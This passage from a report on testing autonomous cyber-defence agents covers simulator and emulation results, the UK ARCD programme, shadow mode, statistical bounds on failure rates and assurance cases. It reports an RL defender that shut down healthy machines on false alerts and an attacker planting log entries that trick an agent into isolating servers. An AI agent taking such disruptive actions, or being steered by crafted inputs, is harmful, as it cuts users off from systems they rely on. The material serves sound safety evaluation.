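| 100 | 14.88% | 1.40% | 5.10% | 0.05% |
| 1,010 | 17.95% | 1.00% | 15.20% | 0.00% |

The researchers retrained the RL agent for each network but used the language model unchanged, which would be a great advantage for a firm whose network keeps growing. The choice of model matters, though. A cybersecurity model of the same size let the attacker spread on 14.45% of turns in the largest network. The gains were also much smaller when a language model chose only the segment and RL chose the action.

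Each result comes from 20 episodes with a scripted attacker and a single random seed. The score deducts ten points for isolating a healthy machine, but the published rates measure only how the attacker fared, so they don't show how many healthy machines the language model isolated in reaching 1%. The wholesaler would need that number before any other.

### From the simulator to real software

An emulated network runs real operating systems and security tools on virtual machines. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and then tested them on an emulated network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They collected 134 two-hour episodes, and in many of them automated users exchanged emails and opened files during the attack.

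The defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other network segments. The defender's cost combined the value of what the attacker reached with the value of the machines the defender took offline. A "guided" attacker headed for the payroll server, while an "exploratory" one chose targets more randomly. With users present, the average costs were as follows.

| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
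|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| RL agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| RL agent trained with false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender. The first RL agent was very good at stopping the attack, but 11,770 of its 13,205 penalty points came from its own shutdowns and blocks. The simulated users' ordinary work set off false alerts, and the agent treated them as real. The second RL agent had trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts, and this change alone cut the penalty by more than half. A firm should therefore check whether a vendor's simulator includes realistic false alerts.

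Only five people took part, three against one attacker and two against the other, so their averages are rough. But they ignored false alerts far better than the agents did. The test may also exaggerate the harm done by a mistake, because the defenders had no command for turning a machine back on. The same agents might have looked much better with a quick rollback. Nyberg and colleagues still consider their approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts.

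### Britain's six-phase blueprint

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) tried to take agents from simulators to military equipment. It aimed to develop "self-defending, self-recovering concepts" for military platforms, according to *Python Developers to Support the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Project* (2021), a contract document from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Another Dstl contract document, *Automatic Jack* (2021), sets out four years of funding and explains that military networks were becoming more complex and attacks more sophisticated.

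These documents predate the test blueprint, so the main public description of it comes from QinetiQ, the defence company that developed it for Dstl. The blueprint has six phases, though QinetiQ's summary does not name them. QinetiQ describes the process as repeated evaluation and refinement, which reduces uncertainty and keeps the list of main risks up to date. The aim is to build up evidence of whether an agent is safe and fit for purpose.

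QinetiQ applied the blueprint to agents that other companies had trained, which at least separated the evaluators from the builders. The agents trained in a simulator, PrimAITE, and the best one moved to PalisAIDE, a more realistic virtual network. Evaluators scored the agents by "mission success criteria", meaning how well the network's users could still do their jobs. Using a network with no attack and no defender as a baseline, they measured the effect of attacks, how well the agent could recover the network, and any harm it did when nobody was attacking.

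The wholesaler could make the same comparison. Suppose, using invented figures, that it normally handles 100 orders an hour without the agent and 97 with it, and that during an attack it handles 20 without the agent and 80 with it. The agent saves 60 orders an hour during attacks and loses three an hour the rest of the time. It would increase the year's total orders only if the firm were under attack for more than about 4.8% of the year, or 17 days. A test that included only attacks would not show the loss of three orders an hour.

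ARCD also put agents on military systems. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, published by Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led the agents' development, reports that the engineering firm BMT worked with Dstl to deploy one on a replica of a Royal Navy platform management system, which controls a ship's machinery. Another agent was deployed on a Dstl drone system, and the first field trials showed that it could connect to the drone and carry out responses. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls the naval work a world first. Neither that article nor QinetiQ's summary gives an error rate, so the demonstrations are evidence that such agents can run on military equipment, but little evidence of how safely they do so.

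ARCD's researchers also let the attacker adapt. A poster by Frazer-Nash (2024) defines "exploitability" as how much an attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to the ones the defender handles worst. In the second CAGE challenge, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50, which means the attacker could no longer find better tactics. In PrimAITE it fell by 81% but stayed above zero. Failing to find better tactics doesn't prove that none exist, and a human attacker may try tactics that the automated one can't. Near the end of the programme, its first exercise with human attackers was planned but had not yet taken place.

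### Shadow mode and limited live use

In shadow mode, the agent monitors the wholesaler's own stock counts, payroll runs and administrators for the first time. An engineer should judge each action it proposes and a sample of the alerts it ignores. Real attacks will be rare, so the firm should stage some harmless ones to test whether the agent detects them.

Shadow mode can't show what happens after the agent acts. If at two o'clock the agent proposes to isolate a server, the server stays connected and keeps producing alerts, so the agent may propose the same isolation thirty times by three. Those proposals should count as one mistake. In live operation, the first isolation would change the network and alert the intruder, and the agent would have to deal with both.

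Limited live use supplies that missing evidence. After rehearsing the recovery, the wholesaler might let the agent isolate a few web servers during office hours, choosing servers with working spares. But good evidence builds up slowly. At four isolations a month, the agent would take more than six years to reach 300. The firm will therefore have to combine live results with staged attacks and emulation, and widen the agent's authority one permission at a time.

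### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent takes no harmful action in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, as in the assessor's earlier test, the bound is 1%, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could still take ten harmful ones a day. To lower the bound to 0.01%, or one harmful action every ten days, the firm needs about 30,000 clean trials. If a single harmful action occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the firm needs about 47,000 trials to reach 0.01%.

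The firm also has to count the versions that failed testing. If the developers try five versions that each have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one completes 300 trials without a failure is about 22%.

Independent tests are hard to get. A month of shadow mode might produce 30,000 decisions, but the 500 made during one stock count largely test the same judgement. If mistakes cluster this way, the wholesaler should count nights instead of decisions. Even after thirty nights without a mistake, the true rate of bad nights could still be as high as about one in ten.

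The trials must also resemble real use. Let *m* be the share of real activity that the tests left out. In the worst case the agent fails every time on that share, so the bound becomes

*p* ≤ (1 − *m*) × 3/*n* + *m*

If the tests left out work that makes up 2% of activity, such as the month-end accounts run, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate after 30,000 clean trials is about 2%. More trials of the same kind would hardly lower it, and the firm would learn much more from testing the agent during one month-end.

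The test result is even less reliable when an attacker can choose which cases the agent sees. Suppose one log entry in 100,000 would make the agent isolate a healthy server. Thirty thousand random trials would have a 74% chance of missing every such entry, but an attacker who finds one can send it every time. The firm has to rely mostly on limits outside the agent to protect against deliberate deception, and it has to test those limits.

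### From results to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The main claim must be specific enough to test, and "the agent is safe" is too vague. The wholesaler could instead claim that, during office hours, the agent can isolate web servers that have working spares without causing unacceptable harm. The smaller claims might look like this.

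| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely isolates a healthy web server | Six months of shadow mode, with an engineer's verdict on every proposal | The period included no major sale |
| It limits attacks better than the existing playbook | Emulated attacks with the agent, the playbook and no defence | The attacker followed a script |
| Nobody can use it to close the online shop | Testers fooled the agent, but the network controller kept one server connected | Testers had two weeks |
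| Engineers can reverse a mistake within ten minutes | Timed drills | Engineers knew the date of each drill |
| The agent in use is the one the firm tested | Version records and signed updates | The vendor hosts the model and could change it |

Someone who did not build or buy the agent should fill in the last column, because people who want approval tend to collect favourable evidence. The authorising official can respond to a doubt by asking for another test or narrowing the claim. For example, the official could keep the agent in the advisory state during sales until shadow mode has covered a sale.

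For now, the official has to decide how much evidence is enough, because the case doesn't determine it and QinetiQ lists acceptance frameworks for defence agents as work still to be done. The amount should depend on the harm a mistake could do. Three hundred trials without an error may be plenty for an action that costs $20 to reverse, but far too few for isolating an identity server.

### Changes that should trigger retesting

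An assurance case stops being valid when one of its assumptions does. The wholesaler might respond to each kind of change as follows.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, trained policy, prompt or tool | Suspend the agent's power to act alone. Repeat the simulation and emulation tests, then return to shadow mode |
| New permission or response action | Keep the existing powers, and test the new one from emulation onwards |
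| New type of server, or new monitoring software | Use the advisory state for the affected machines until shadow mode has covered them |
| News of a trick that fools this agent or a similar one | Suspend the actions it could trigger, and run adversarial tests |
| Any action outside the envelope | Halt the agent and investigate |
| More false containments than expected | Use the advisory state until someone finds the cause |

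A retrained agent should get a full retest, even if the developers use the same training method and keep the agent's name, because it can behave much worse than before. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP again with a partly repaired version of its training program, three runs that differed only in their random starting points averaged between −190 and −317.

How much a network change affects an agent depends on the agent's design. In Wolk and colleagues' test, swapping two servers tripled the best agent's losses. Nyberg and colleagues built their agents for networks that change, and removing machines did not significantly affect them. The wholesaler can ask its vendor which changes the agent should tolerate and then test a few.

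Gradual drift is harder to catch because nobody announces it. Suppose the firm expects one false containment a month and suspends the agent if it sees four. A healthy agent would reach four by chance in only about 2% of months. But if the true rate tripled, the firm would have only about a 35% chance of noticing in any one month, and would take nearly three months on average to notice. It can shorten the delay by replaying the same recorded nights to the agent every week and comparing the responses. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract should require notice before any update and let the firm keep the old version until the new one has passed testing.
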